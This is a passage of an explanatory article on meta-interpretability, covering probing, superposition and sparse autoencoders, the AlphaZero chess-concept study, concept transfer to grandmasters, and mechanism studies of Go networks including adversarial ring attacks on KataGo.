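# Meta-interpretability: studying whether neural networks can be interpreted at all

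## What it means to ask whether a network can be interpreted

Meta-interpretability is the study of whether people can understand the internals of a neural network at all. People write the instructions in an ordinary program, but an automatic training procedure chooses the numbers that a neural network runs on. Interpretability researchers try to work out how those numbers turn an input into an output. In most papers in the field, they try to explain one network or one of its behaviours. Researchers in meta-interpretability ask whether networks of that kind have an explanation that a person could follow, and how anyone could tell before spending years looking for it.

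The term "meta-interpretability" comes from a comment on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. A reader had posted a link to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), which looked for human chess ideas inside the network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Tom McGrath, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the work contained little interpretability and was "more meta-interpretability in a sense", by which he meant "studying whether interpretability should in principle be possible".

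The name "meta-interpretability" did not catch on. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a very long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), sorts current research into six orientations, but the term does not appear in their names or in any other heading in the table of contents. The question itself is common, though. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that many researchers have asked whether anyone can fully uncover a network's computations, and that work so far has dissected toy models or small fragments of larger ones.

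### Weights, activations and why they are hard to read

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to produce a new list for the next layer. One common kind of layer computes h = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W is the table of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers in h are the layer's activations, and together they form a vector. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input.

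Here is a network small enough to read. It takes two numbers, a and b, and has two neurons (a neuron is one position in a layer, with its own weights):

h₁ = ReLU(a − b)  h₂ = ReLU(b − a)  output = h₁ + h₂

For a = 7 and b = 3, the activations are 4 and 0, and the output is 4. Swapping the inputs swaps the activations, and the output is still 4. School algebra is enough to see from the weights that the network returns the distance between a and b.

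AlphaZero's chess network has 20 layers with 16,384 activations in each, and large language models are far bigger. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a researcher can know every weight in a network, compute its output for any input, and change any number inside it exactly, and still not understand it. They compare this researcher to a physicist who can see and move every particle but has no theory of the weather. In the terms they take from the vision scientist David Marr, the researcher fully knows the implementation but not the algorithm it carries out or the purpose the algorithm serves.

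Networks are hard to interpret partly because of how they are trained. Training adjusts each weight to reduce the network's errors, and ordinary training has no term that rewards a tidy arrangement. A single weight also means very little apart from the others. In the small network above, doubling the weights leading into h₁ and halving the weight leading out of it would leave every output unchanged. The neurons and layers that a programmer would point to also need not be the parts in which the computation happens. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) cites mechanisms that run across several layers as a sign that the real units of computation are functional rather than architectural. A researcher therefore has to find the units before explaining what they do.

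### The basic concepts and tools

A concept is a property of inputs that people can define, such as "the queen can be captured" in chess or "a is larger than b" for the small network. A linear probe is a simple model that tests whether a concept can be predicted from a layer's activations. The researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the activations, labels each input by hand or by program, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label. In the small network, h₁ − h₂ always equals a − b, so a probe with weights 1 and −1 identifies the larger number every time. Careful researchers add a control, such as fitting the same probe to a network with random weights. If the probe does as well there, its success is due to the input or the probe itself rather than to training.

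A probe can also succeed on information that the network never uses. Suppose the small network had a third neuron, h₃ = ReLU(a), whose outgoing weight is zero. A probe could read from h₃ whether a is larger than 5, even though h₃ has no effect on the output. Researchers can check whether the network uses an activation through a causal intervention, in which they change the activation and watch the output. With inputs 7 and 3, setting h₁ to zero drops the output from 4 to 0, while setting h₃ to any value changes nothing. Barez and colleagues use causal intervention as the criterion for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for the actual steps of a computation. By this criterion, probing doesn't count as mechanistic interpretability unless someone uses its findings to intervene.

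Unlike a concept, which belongs to people, a feature is a property of inputs that the network itself represents, whether or not anyone has a name for it. In the simplest case, a single neuron represents the feature. For example, a neuron might be strongly active at the word "blue", stay near zero elsewhere, and push the output towards blue-related words when a researcher raises its activation. Usage varies, however. Barez and colleagues let "concept" cover units of information that have no natural human description, and they complain that the literature uses both words loosely. Much of the research task is to find out how far the network's features overlap with people's concepts.

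Neurons like the "blue" one are the exception. Many neurons respond to several things that look unrelated, and the leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can store three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane, like the arms of a three-pointed star: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A feature's score is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the matching number in that feature's direction. When one feature is present, it scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. This works as long as the features seldom occur together, because when two do, each scores only 0.5. Neither neuron has a clear meaning by itself, since the first changes its value for all three features and the second for two of them. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis.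 Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons came to respond to several things even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to undo the packing. It learns a large dictionary of directions φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and rewrites each activation vector h as a sum

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

in which nearly all the strengths α are zero. Its training penalises both a poor reconstruction and a long list of nonzero strengths. In the star example it would rewrite the activations (−0.5, 0.87) as "1 times the second entry", and the researcher would have one number for one feature. Researchers have pulled millions of features out of language models this way. Many of those may be illusory or play no causal part, as Barez and colleagues warn, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a larger dictionary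 can rebuild the activations better while splitting one human concept across several entries.

Features and neurons are the parts of a computation. A circuit is a subset of those parts, with the connections between them, that reproduces one of the network's behaviours. For example, h₁ and its connections are a circuit for what the small network does when a is larger than b, because every answer in that range stays correct if h₂ is deleted.

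A faithful explanation describes the computation the network actually performs. The claim that the small network "finds the larger number, finds the smaller one, and subtracts" predicts every output correctly, but it is false. For inputs 7 and 3, that procedure passes through the values 7 and 3, while h₁ and h₂ hold 4 and 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call matching the network's outputs behavioural faithfulness. They reserve explanatory faithfulness for an explanation whose intermediate values, layer by layer, closely match the network's activations over a given range of inputs. The distinction matters for feasibility because a plausible story that fits the outputs is much easier to find than an account of the steps.

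### "What does it do?" and "could anyone find out?"

A successful explanation of a network settles both questions for that network. If an attempt fails, both stay open, because the team may have used the wrong tools or stopped too early, or the network may have contained nothing a person could understand, and researchers can't tell which from the failure alone. A feasibility study is an experiment or a proof meant to show which situation researchers are in, for a whole kind of network, without requiring a full explanation.

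Most interpretability research goes ahead without establishing whether networks can be interpreted. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as guided by a belief that networks can be described in a way that is both mechanistic and understandable to humans. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this belief the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They state it as a conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, meaning networks that do well on inputs that were not in their training data. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without this principle.

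Part of the case for optimism comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of compression. A table of a pendulum's positions can run to any length, yet one equation and the starting conditions reproduce all of it, because the motion has structure. The world has similar structure, the training data inherit it, and a network can only handle new inputs if it has learned some of it. So there should be a description of the network's behaviour that is much shorter than a list of its answers. This is a decent argument that a short description exists, but not that people could understand it. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a zip file is shorter than the original document and no easier to understand. The conjecture therefore also requires a short description that a person can follow, which could exist for chess but not for proteins.

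### What a feasibility study can measure

"Can it be interpreted?" breaks up into several questions, and a given study usually measures one or two of them.

- Do the network's internal states correspond to human concepts? Probes with controls are the usual instrument. They find only what somebody thought to define, and the reader who shared *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, worried that nobody could reliably write down the concepts in fuzzier domains than chess.
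- Can people understand the features? Here the study starts from the network's side. It might show people a set of inputs that activate a feature and test whether they can say what the inputs have in common, or pick out the next one. Features that matter to the computation and have no natural human description have received little study, according to Barez and colleagues.
- Do the methods carry over to a new architecture? Current methods focus on the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each part of a transformer adds its result to a shared running total, which lets a researcher split the computation into separate contributions. Other designs may not offer that convenience.
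- Is the explanation unique? Researchers call this identifiability: the evidence singles out one explanation and rules out the rest.
- How costly is it to find? The bill includes computing power and researchers' time, and what counts most is how fast it grows with the size of the network.
- How long must a complete explanation be? *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) offers a theorem on this point, according to which a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all go together.

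The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. If a network has memorised a million images with randomly assigned labels, each stored pair of image and label is easy to understand. But random labels can't be compressed, so the complete explanation is as long as the list of pairs. The full explanation of the small network from earlier fits on one line and takes a minute to understand, yet some of that network's behaviours have more than one circuit. When a equals b, the output is 0, and either h₁ or h₂ alone reproduces this, so no experiment confined to such inputs could show which of them is "the" circuit for that behaviour.

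Faithfulness and readability can also conflict. *From Approximation to Emergence* says an explanation should track the computation the model performs, be inspectable by a person, and hold beyond the examples used to find it. A large graph that a program extracts automatically may be faithful but unreadable, while a small circuit labelled by hand may read well but leave out half of the computation. The variables that a shorter explanation drops may also be the ones that matter on rare inputs, which are often the inputs of most interest to anyone who wants interpretability as a safety check.

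*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* argues that if a strong network's representations bore no resemblance to human concepts, people's ability to understand faithful explanations of its decisions would be limited. But finding familiar concepts with a probe is not enough to show that a network can be interpreted. A network could represent "the queen can be captured" in a form that any probe can read and still choose its moves largely by properties that no chess player has ever named.

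## AlphaZero's chess network and the search for human concepts

By 2021 researchers had found human concepts inside several neural networks. Some image classifiers had neurons that responded to recognisable things in a picture, and the activations of some language models reflected the grammatical structure of a sentence. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* treats these results as weaker evidence than they look. All of these networks had learned from material that people produced. Training a classifier to sort pictures into "cat" and "dog", for example, already gives it two human concepts. The networks also performed worse than people, so any similarity to people might disappear as they improved.

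AlphaZero started from random weights and the rules of chess, never saw a human game, and became stronger than both top human players and the engines that had beaten them. Tom McGrath and his co-authors, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, therefore used it as a hard test. If human concepts appear even in AlphaZero, they should appear in other networks. If they don't appear in AlphaZero, further attempts to interpret it are unlikely to succeed.

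AlphaZero's superhuman strength comes from the whole program, which combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). The search runs the network repeatedly as it tries out sequences of moves, then picks a move. McGrath's team probed the network alone, which plays less well without the search, so the test is a little easier than the word "superhuman" implies.

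### Turning chess knowledge into numbers

Each of the network's 20 layers is a block of computation that adds its result to a running total:

z_{d+1} = z_d + f_d(z_d)

Here z₀ is the encoded position, z_d is the vector of activations after block d, and f_d is the computation inside the next block. After each block, the network has 256 activations for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in total.

To look for human concepts among these numbers, McGrath's team first had to write each concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. The simplest functions return 1 or 0. "Has the bishop pair", for example, returns 1 if the player to move has a bishop on light squares and another on dark squares. Chess is unusually convenient here because programmers had already written many such functions. Stockfish 8, a leading conventional engine, uses formulas written by hand to score material,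 mobility, king safety, threats, space and the balance between different combinations of pieces, then merges these scores into a total. The team used those scores as concepts and wrote 116 more, such as whether the player to move is in check or can capture the opponent's queen.

They then drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games, and computed the concepts and the network's activations for the positions in them. For each concept they fitted a linear probe

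g(z_d) = w · z_d + b

on up to 100,000 of these positions, choosing the weights w and the constant b to make the following as small as possible:

average of (g(z_d) − c(z₀))² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the concept, which is the function c. The second term penalises every weight, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. If λ were zero, the probe could use all 16,384 activations and fit chance patterns in the training positions. A larger λ pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, which is why the probe is called sparse. For yes-or-no concepts, the weighted sum also passes through a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1. Training the probe did not change AlphaZero's own weights.

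### What an r² of 0.75 means

The team scored each probe on 30,000 positions that it had not used for fitting. For concepts with a range of values, the score is r², which compares the probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the probe) / (sum of squared errors of the average)

Suppose four positions have Stockfish scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Guessing their average, 0, for every position gives squared errors of 4, 1, 1 and 4, which total 10. A probe that predicts −0.5, −1.5, 1 and 2 has squared errors of 2.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, which total 2.5, so its r² is 1 − 2.5/10 = 0.75. This probe is exactly right about two of the positions but puts the two worst ones in the wrong order. Whenever r² is 0.75, the typical error is half that of guessing the average, because the square root of 1 − 0.75 is 0.5.

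Yes-or-no concepts use a different score, the share of correct predictions rescaled so that random guessing scores 0. A probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8. The team balanced the examples so that "yes" and "no" were equally common. Without this, a probe for a rare concept could score well by always predicting "no".

The score measures how accessible the network's computation has made a concept. The network can't add information about the concept, because the position on the board already determines whether the queen can be captured, and a suitable program could work it out from z₀. But the network can rearrange the information so that a simple weighted sum is enough to read it. McGrath and colleagues explain this using predictive V-information, which is the information available to an observer with limited computational ability. For an observer who can only use linear functions,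 it is proportional to the best r² they can reach. The probes had to be simple because a powerful probe could compute the concept by itself and would succeed on almost anything.

### Controls and the "what-when-where" plots

A probe can read some concepts straight from the raw input, before the network has processed it. For example, the input marks the square of every pawn, so a probe can calculate the difference in the number of pawns perfectly by adding 1 for each pawn of the player to move and subtracting 1 for each of the opponent's. The team therefore probed the raw input as well as every block.

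Another control replaced the concepts with random labels. The probes then scored zero everywhere, which shows that the method doesn't find patterns where there are none. The paper's 2022 version in the journal *PNAS* also counts the untrained network, which has random weights, as a control.

The team's "what-when-where" plots include two of the controls. Each plot shows one concept (the what), with the training step on one horizontal axis (the when), the block on the other (the where) and the probe's score as the height. Block 0 is the raw input and step 0 is the untrained network. Where the surface rises above both of those edges, training has made the concept easier to read. The team trained a separate probe for each point on the surface.

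### Which concepts the probes found, and when

Many of the plots have the same shape. Scores start low, in many cases stay low until about training step 32,000 of a million, and then rise quickly. Within the trained network, scores increase over the early blocks and level off after about block 10. From step 64,000 onwards, probes reading the network after ten blocks predict Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75.

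That last figure is the study's best-known result, but the results for narrower concepts are stronger evidence that AlphaZero has human concepts. Stockfish's total is an estimate of who is winning, and AlphaZero's network is trained to estimate the same thing. Two decent estimates of one quantity will largely agree even if they share no intermediate steps, just as a mercury thermometer and an electronic one give similar readings. Probes could also detect whether the player is in check and whether the opponent's queen can be captured, neither of which is equivalent to winning.

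The score for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move keeps rising through the whole network instead of levelling off at block 10. A mate threat depends on what could happen one move later, so this result suggests that the network looks ahead a little without help from the search.

Other concepts become harder to read as AlphaZero improves. Stockfish's threats score becomes easier to predict from the network during training, then harder. After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's material score also becomes harder to predict from the later blocks. The network may use the concept early on and not need to keep it in readable form. Or it may have developed a better measure than Stockfish's formula, in which case a falling r² would be a sign of progress. Since r² measures only agreement with Stockfish's formula, it isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

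Some concepts never become predictable, and many of those are about pawns. Chess players consider pawn structure central to strategy, so this is a real gap between AlphaZero's knowledge and human knowledge, unless the probes failed to detect concepts that the network does represent.

The team trained AlphaZero again from different random weights and found broadly similar concepts in the resulting networks. This similarity is more interesting because the networks differed in how they played the opening. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two replies that experts regard as about equally good. After a million training steps, two of four runs gave one reply a probability of more than 85%, while the remaining two gave the other more than 88%.

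DeepMind has not released AlphaZero, so nobody outside the company can check the original result. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) repeats the probing on Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that trains networks the same way and publishes them. The paper tests eight concepts and a set of random labels on a network of almost identical design, saved at 12 points in its training, and reports a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results. The finding therefore doesn't depend on something peculiar to DeepMind's program, although the eight concepts are a small part of the original list.

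### What the probe got wrong

McGrath's team also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. For the fully trained network at block 10, these were the worst 0.05% of the test positions, or about 15. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

Their proposed explanation is that the two programs search differently. If Black has just taken White's queen with a queen and White is about to take back, a count of the pieces puts White a queen behind, although material will be level again one move later. Stockfish's formula can ignore the coming recapture because the search applies it only after a sequence of captures is over. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of the exchange, so its network has to allow for the recapture, or the evaluation will be badly wrong.

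This is a good example of how a low score can mislead. The probe disagreed with the human-written formula in these positions because the network's activations contained something that the formula left out and that a chess player could easily understand. The team says it didn't search for a striking case, and that this was the first combination of concept, block and training step it tried. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because the team did not alter the activations to see whether the evaluation would change as predicted.

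### From readable concepts to the network's evaluation

As the small network in the previous section showed, a probe can read information that has no effect on the output. To get closer to what AlphaZero uses, the team set the activations aside and tried to predict the network's evaluation directly from human concepts. They fitted

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

where c is a short list of concepts, v̂ is the predicted evaluation and tanh squeezes the result between −1 and +1. The weights w show how much each concept contributes to the prediction.

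They first fitted weights using only the difference in the number of each kind of piece. Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth about 3 pawns, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The fitted weights, divided by the weight for a pawn, settled close to these conventional values after about 128,000 training steps, although nobody had given them to AlphaZero.

When Stockfish's six broader scores replaced the piece counts, material and space were the first to get a weight clearly different from zero, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, and their weights became substantial from about 32,000, around when the probes began to detect them. ChessBase's article, also titled *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, compares this to how people learn chess, counting pieces first and picking up subtler considerations later.

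Probes could read Stockfish's imbalance score, which rates combinations of pieces, from the early blocks but not from the last one. The score also had almost no weight in predicting the evaluation. This fits the idea that the network computes the score, or something close to it, but doesn't carry it through to the output.

Before he had seen the other results, Kramnik studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 of its games against the version from step 16,000. Kramnik attributed this to the older version's crude evaluation of material, which led it into losing exchanges. He thought the next improvement, up to step 64,000, was mainly in king safety. The regression found the same order, with material before king safety. But AlphaZero was improving at many things over the same period, so the matching order doesn't show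 that any particular concept was responsible for the stronger play.

These results are all correlational, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. They note that methods for testing causes exist, but they wanted to avoid assuming a causal structure that might misrepresent the network. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) reports similar probing results for a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. It also tests whether the program's play reflects the concepts that the probes detect.

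### Looking without a list of concepts

To take a first look at what the network might contain beyond the listed concepts, the team used non-negative matrix factorisation, which uses no labels. After each block, the network has 256 numbers for every square. The method searches for 36 fixed patterns of 256 numbers, called factors, such that the numbers for any square are close to a weighted sum of the patterns, with weights that vary from square to square. Neither the patterns nor the weights may be negative, so the patterns cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make each one easier to understand separately.

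Each factor has a value for every square, so a researcher can colour the board by those values and look for what the highlighted squares have in common. Some factors marked threats from the opponent's pieces, and others marked good moves for the player. McGrath told ChessBase that the meaning of a factor sometimes became clear "with a bit of thought", and that the team didn't yet understand many others. Most of the factors in the later blocks remain unexplained.

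This part of the study addresses more directly whether people can understand the network's own features, but it is much less rigorous than the rest. The team chose the number of factors, and another choice would divide the activations differently. A person who studies a coloured chessboard for long enough may also see a meaning that isn't there. The study did not test the proposed meanings on new positions or measure how often two people would agree on them. The factors justify further research, but they don't provide an estimate of how much of the network people could understand.

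### Limits of the probes

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* discusses what its probes can't establish. No particular score marks the point at which a network "represents" a concept. An r² of 0.75 is well above the controls but leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained. The remainder could be noise, a difference between AlphaZero's concept and Stockfish's, or a sign that the network represents something similar but not the same. A rise above the controls is good evidence that training has produced some computation relevant to the concept, but whether that counts as "having the concept" depends partly on how the phrase is defined.

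The concepts are also correlated. A player who is ahead in material tends to have more mobile pieces and to make more threats. Suppose a network tracked only material, and the correlation between material and Stockfish's total score was 0.9. A probe for the total score would then reach an r² of 0.9² = 0.81, even though the network made no wider assessment of the position. A network may therefore represent fewer things than the number of high-scoring concepts suggests.

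A sparse probe can also make the opposite error, missing a concept that the network represents clearly, square by square. The activations are tied to squares, while many concepts concern the whole board. If the network marked some kind of weak pawn on the square where it stands, a probe for "there is a weak pawn somewhere" would need at least one weight for each of the 48 squares a pawn can occupy, and the penalty on weights discourages this. This might account for some of the failures with pawn concepts, though the scores alone can't confirm it. A more flexible probe would miss less, but its successes would be weaker evidence about the network.

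Another limitation is that every position in the probing data came from a human game, although AlphaZero never trained on any. This can't have put human concepts into the network, but it means the scores apply only to the kinds of position people reach, which are also the kinds their concepts were made for. The match with human concepts could be worse in stranger positions, for which the study gives no scores.

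### Is chess a hard enough test?

A LessWrong commenter on the paper said he would have been shocked if nobody could relate AlphaZero's internals to human chess concepts. He noted that people invented chess and have studied it for centuries, and that the best grandmasters still often agree with AlphaZero's choice of move. On this view, McGrath's team picked a domain in which human concepts are exceptionally good, so success there is weak evidence about other domains.

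Bayes' rule makes the objection precise. Let H be the claim that networks trained in most domains develop human concepts. The odds on H after the experiment equal the odds before it multiplied by

P(concepts found in AlphaZero | H) / P(concepts found in AlphaZero | not H)

Suppose someone starts with 50% confidence in H. They think the concepts would show up in AlphaZero with a probability of 95% if H is true, and still 80% if H is false, because chess is such a favourable case. The ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so finding the concepts raises their confidence to only 54%. Finding nothing would have been far more informative, since the ratio would then be 0.05/0.20 and their confidence would fall to 20%. The figures are invented, but with any similar set, finding the concepts changes confidence much less than not finding them, because they were likely to show up either way.

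How much we learn from finding a human concept in the network depends on the concept. A player in check has to get out of it, so a network that predicts legal moves must detect check in some form, and we learn little from a probe that finds it. Finding king safety would be more informative, because people arrived at that concept by judgement, as a summary of what tends to go wrong. A program that taught itself could conceivably have won its games with a different set of summaries.

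AlphaZero's openings show that a strong chess player doesn't have to develop as people did. The team measured the variety of first moves in bits, where 1 bit means two equally likely options. The untrained network had 4.32 bits, the value for choosing equally among all 20 legal first moves. After training it had 2.86 bits, equivalent to about 7 equally likely moves. Among human players, variety rose from 0.33 bits in games recorded before 1800 to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century. Because AlphaZero developed so differently, its overlap with human ideas about king safety and mobility wasn't guaranteed, and 80% may be too high a figure for concepts like these.

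The commenter's point also has a more optimistic reading. Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero* connects the result to the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that very different minds will arrive at the same concepts because the concepts reflect real structure in the world. If players and AlphaZero both discovered king safety because it matters in chess, their agreement is no accident, and something similar should happen in other fields. But the hypothesis only implies that good concepts exist to be found, and chess players have had centuries to find theirs. In a field that people understand poorly, a network could reach a natural concept before anyone has a name for it, and a probe built from existing human concepts would miss it. Even in chess, some endgame positions have a best move that no one can explain except by the calculation itself.

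The other half of the original argument, that a failure to find human concepts would make further study unpromising, depends on how reliable the probes are. The calculation above assumed that they always detect a concept that is present. If they detect it only half the time, the chance of finding nothing is 52.5% when H is true and 60% when it is false. A failed search would then lower confidence in H only from 50% to about 47%, which is too little to justify giving up. With more than a hundred concepts, a complete failure would be harder to blame on the probes, but failure on one group, such as concepts about pawns, could still mean either that the network lacks those concepts or that the probes missed them.

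McGrath's team found a partial failure of this kind in its own data. For most concepts the scores stop rising after about block 10, so the list of human concepts captures little of what the second half of the network adds. The team suggests that the later blocks either select moves or compute features outside the list. It called for new ways to discover concepts rather than concluding that those blocks can't be interpreted. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* takes up that problem and describes viewing the machine through human knowledge as a bias that limits what researchers can find.

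## What later studies of chess and Go networks found

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* predicted that closer study of such networks would uncover more than its probes had. Researchers have since looked for concepts that chess players lack, and for mechanisms, the steps a network takes to get from a position to a move. Most of the work on mechanisms uses two similar public networks, Leela Chess Zero for chess and Leela Zero for Go.

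### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, which people can't provide for a concept they don't have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) got around this by taking their labels from AlphaZero's search. In any position, the search ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. The team assumed that some concept explains the preference. For example, the preferred line might steadily gain space.

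They represented a concept as a vector v with one weight for each activation in a layer. Of all the vectors that separate the two lines, they wanted the one whose weights have the smallest total size, subject to

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ holds the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a rejected line. Suppose a layer had three activations, which were (2, 1, 0) and then (3, 1, 1) in the preferred line, and (1, 1, 2) and then (1, 2, 1) in the rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) scores the preferred line 2 and 3 and the rejected line 1 and 1, so a single weight is enough. Using only the second activation fails at the second step, and using only the third fails at the first.

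With 16,384 activations, some vector will nearly always fit a modest number of comparisons, whether or not it means anything. The team therefore tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In the last layer of the network's main body, the inequalities held on new positions 99% of the time for concepts about pieces, 92% for a standard set of strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's scores. In a causal test, which the 2021 study did not attempt, adding the vector for a strategic theme to the activations made the network solve more puzzles on that theme.

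Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), gives more detail on the search for new concepts. The team generated 1,308 games from a wide range of openings and compared two late versions of AlphaZero whose chess ratings differed by 75 Elo points. They kept 3,974 positions in which the two versions chose different moves and the choice mattered by the stronger version's evaluation. They then looked for a concept in each position.

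Schut and colleagues then discarded most of the concepts they had found. To check that a concept could be taught, they chose as the student an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. They trained it on other positions that exemplified the concept and tested it again. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut attributes the loss to the requirement that the student agree so rarely with the final version at the start, so the figure doesn't show that 97.6% of the concepts are unteachable.

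To check for novelty, the team recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector more accurately than the same number of patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original concepts. "Novel" here means unusual in human games, so a novel concept may be one that players know but reject. Schut acknowledges that almost any complex chess idea resembles an existing one, and the method doesn't produce a written description to compare with the chess literature.

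Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried to solve puzzles built from the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
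| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

Each player saw only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage. Together they solved 13 of 52 before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance if the two sets were equally hard, but Schut and colleagues warn that difficulty may have varied. Unlike the student network's test, the human test also had no control group that studied random AlphaZero positions, so we can't tell whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or just got used to AlphaZero's style.

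The grandmasters' comments make the first explanation more plausible. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes a pawn move, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move leaves a weakness that makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called the idea clever, and found AlphaZero's move in none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and in two of four afterwards. With another concept, a player chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a new one afterwards.

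*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the version published in *PNAS* in 2025, presents the result as evidence that people at the highest level of human play can learn knowledge unique to machines. That seems right for a few concepts selected because a student could learn them. But the grandmasters learned from examples, as chess students usually do, and nobody had to work out how the network computes the concepts. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can acquire the network's knowledge than that they can understand how it works.

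### Ladders and liberties in Go

One of the clearest early examples of how these networks work comes from Go. Players take turns placing stones, and a connected group of stones is captured when it has no liberties, which are the empty points next to it. In a ladder, the attacker threatens capture with every move and the defender escapes by one point each time, so the stones zigzag across the board. The defender runs out of room at the edge. But if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies in the path, the group can connect to it and escape. A player has to spot the ladder breaker from far away before starting the ladder.

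In 2023, researchers studied Leela Zero, a Go network with 40 blocks and 47 million weights, to find the parts that detect ladder breakers. They used activation patching, which means running the network on two similar positions, copying a chosen activation from one run into the other and checking whether the output changes. They found that a very small set of components was responsible for the network's judgement of ladders. One channel, a set of activations with one number for each point on the board, mattered far more than the rest. It appeared close to the earliest point in the network that information from distant stones could reach.

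The researchers avoided KataGo, a stronger Go program, because its input already includes information about ladders. They chose a narrow task because they thought the tools of the time almost certainly could not provide a general understanding of the whole network. Their result shows that a superhuman Go network can contain a compact mechanism for something a human player would recognise.

Leela Zero may not have a general rule for counting liberties. An expert Go player who commented on the work pointed to positions in which the network misjudges whether a large group is one move from capture. A program with a correct general rule would not make this mistake. The commenter concluded that these networks learn heuristics on top of heuristics, which work almost all the time but fail in rare cases that training seldom penalizes.

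KataGo has a similar weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack in which KataGo lets its opponent capture a large group that forms a ring. To find out where the error arises, the researchers compared pairs of positions that differ by a few stones, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. Many saved versions of the network evaluate the two positions very differently. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes repeated rounds of attack on versions of KataGo that had trained against earlier attacks. The new attackers still used rings but varied the group inside, and what KataGo had learned about one variation did not seem to carry over smoothly to the next. We would expect this if the network handled rings through many special cases.

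The commenter also doubted that literal liberties were the right thing to look for. Strong players care about how many moves a capture would actually take, including the attacker's preparatory moves. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture. If the network tracks this number of moves instead, a probe for literal liberties would get a mediocre score, as may have happened with the probe for Stockfish's material score in AlphaZero.

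If the commenter is right about the heuristics, a complete explanation would have to list every special case, as with the memorised images described earlier. A researcher who checked only common positions would probably mistake these cases for a general rule.

### How far ahead a chess network looks

The 2021 probes for mate threats suggested that a chess network looks ahead to some extent without help from the search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this directly on Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate vector of activations for each of the 64 squares. Its attention heads move information between squares, so researchers can trace what passes from one square to another.

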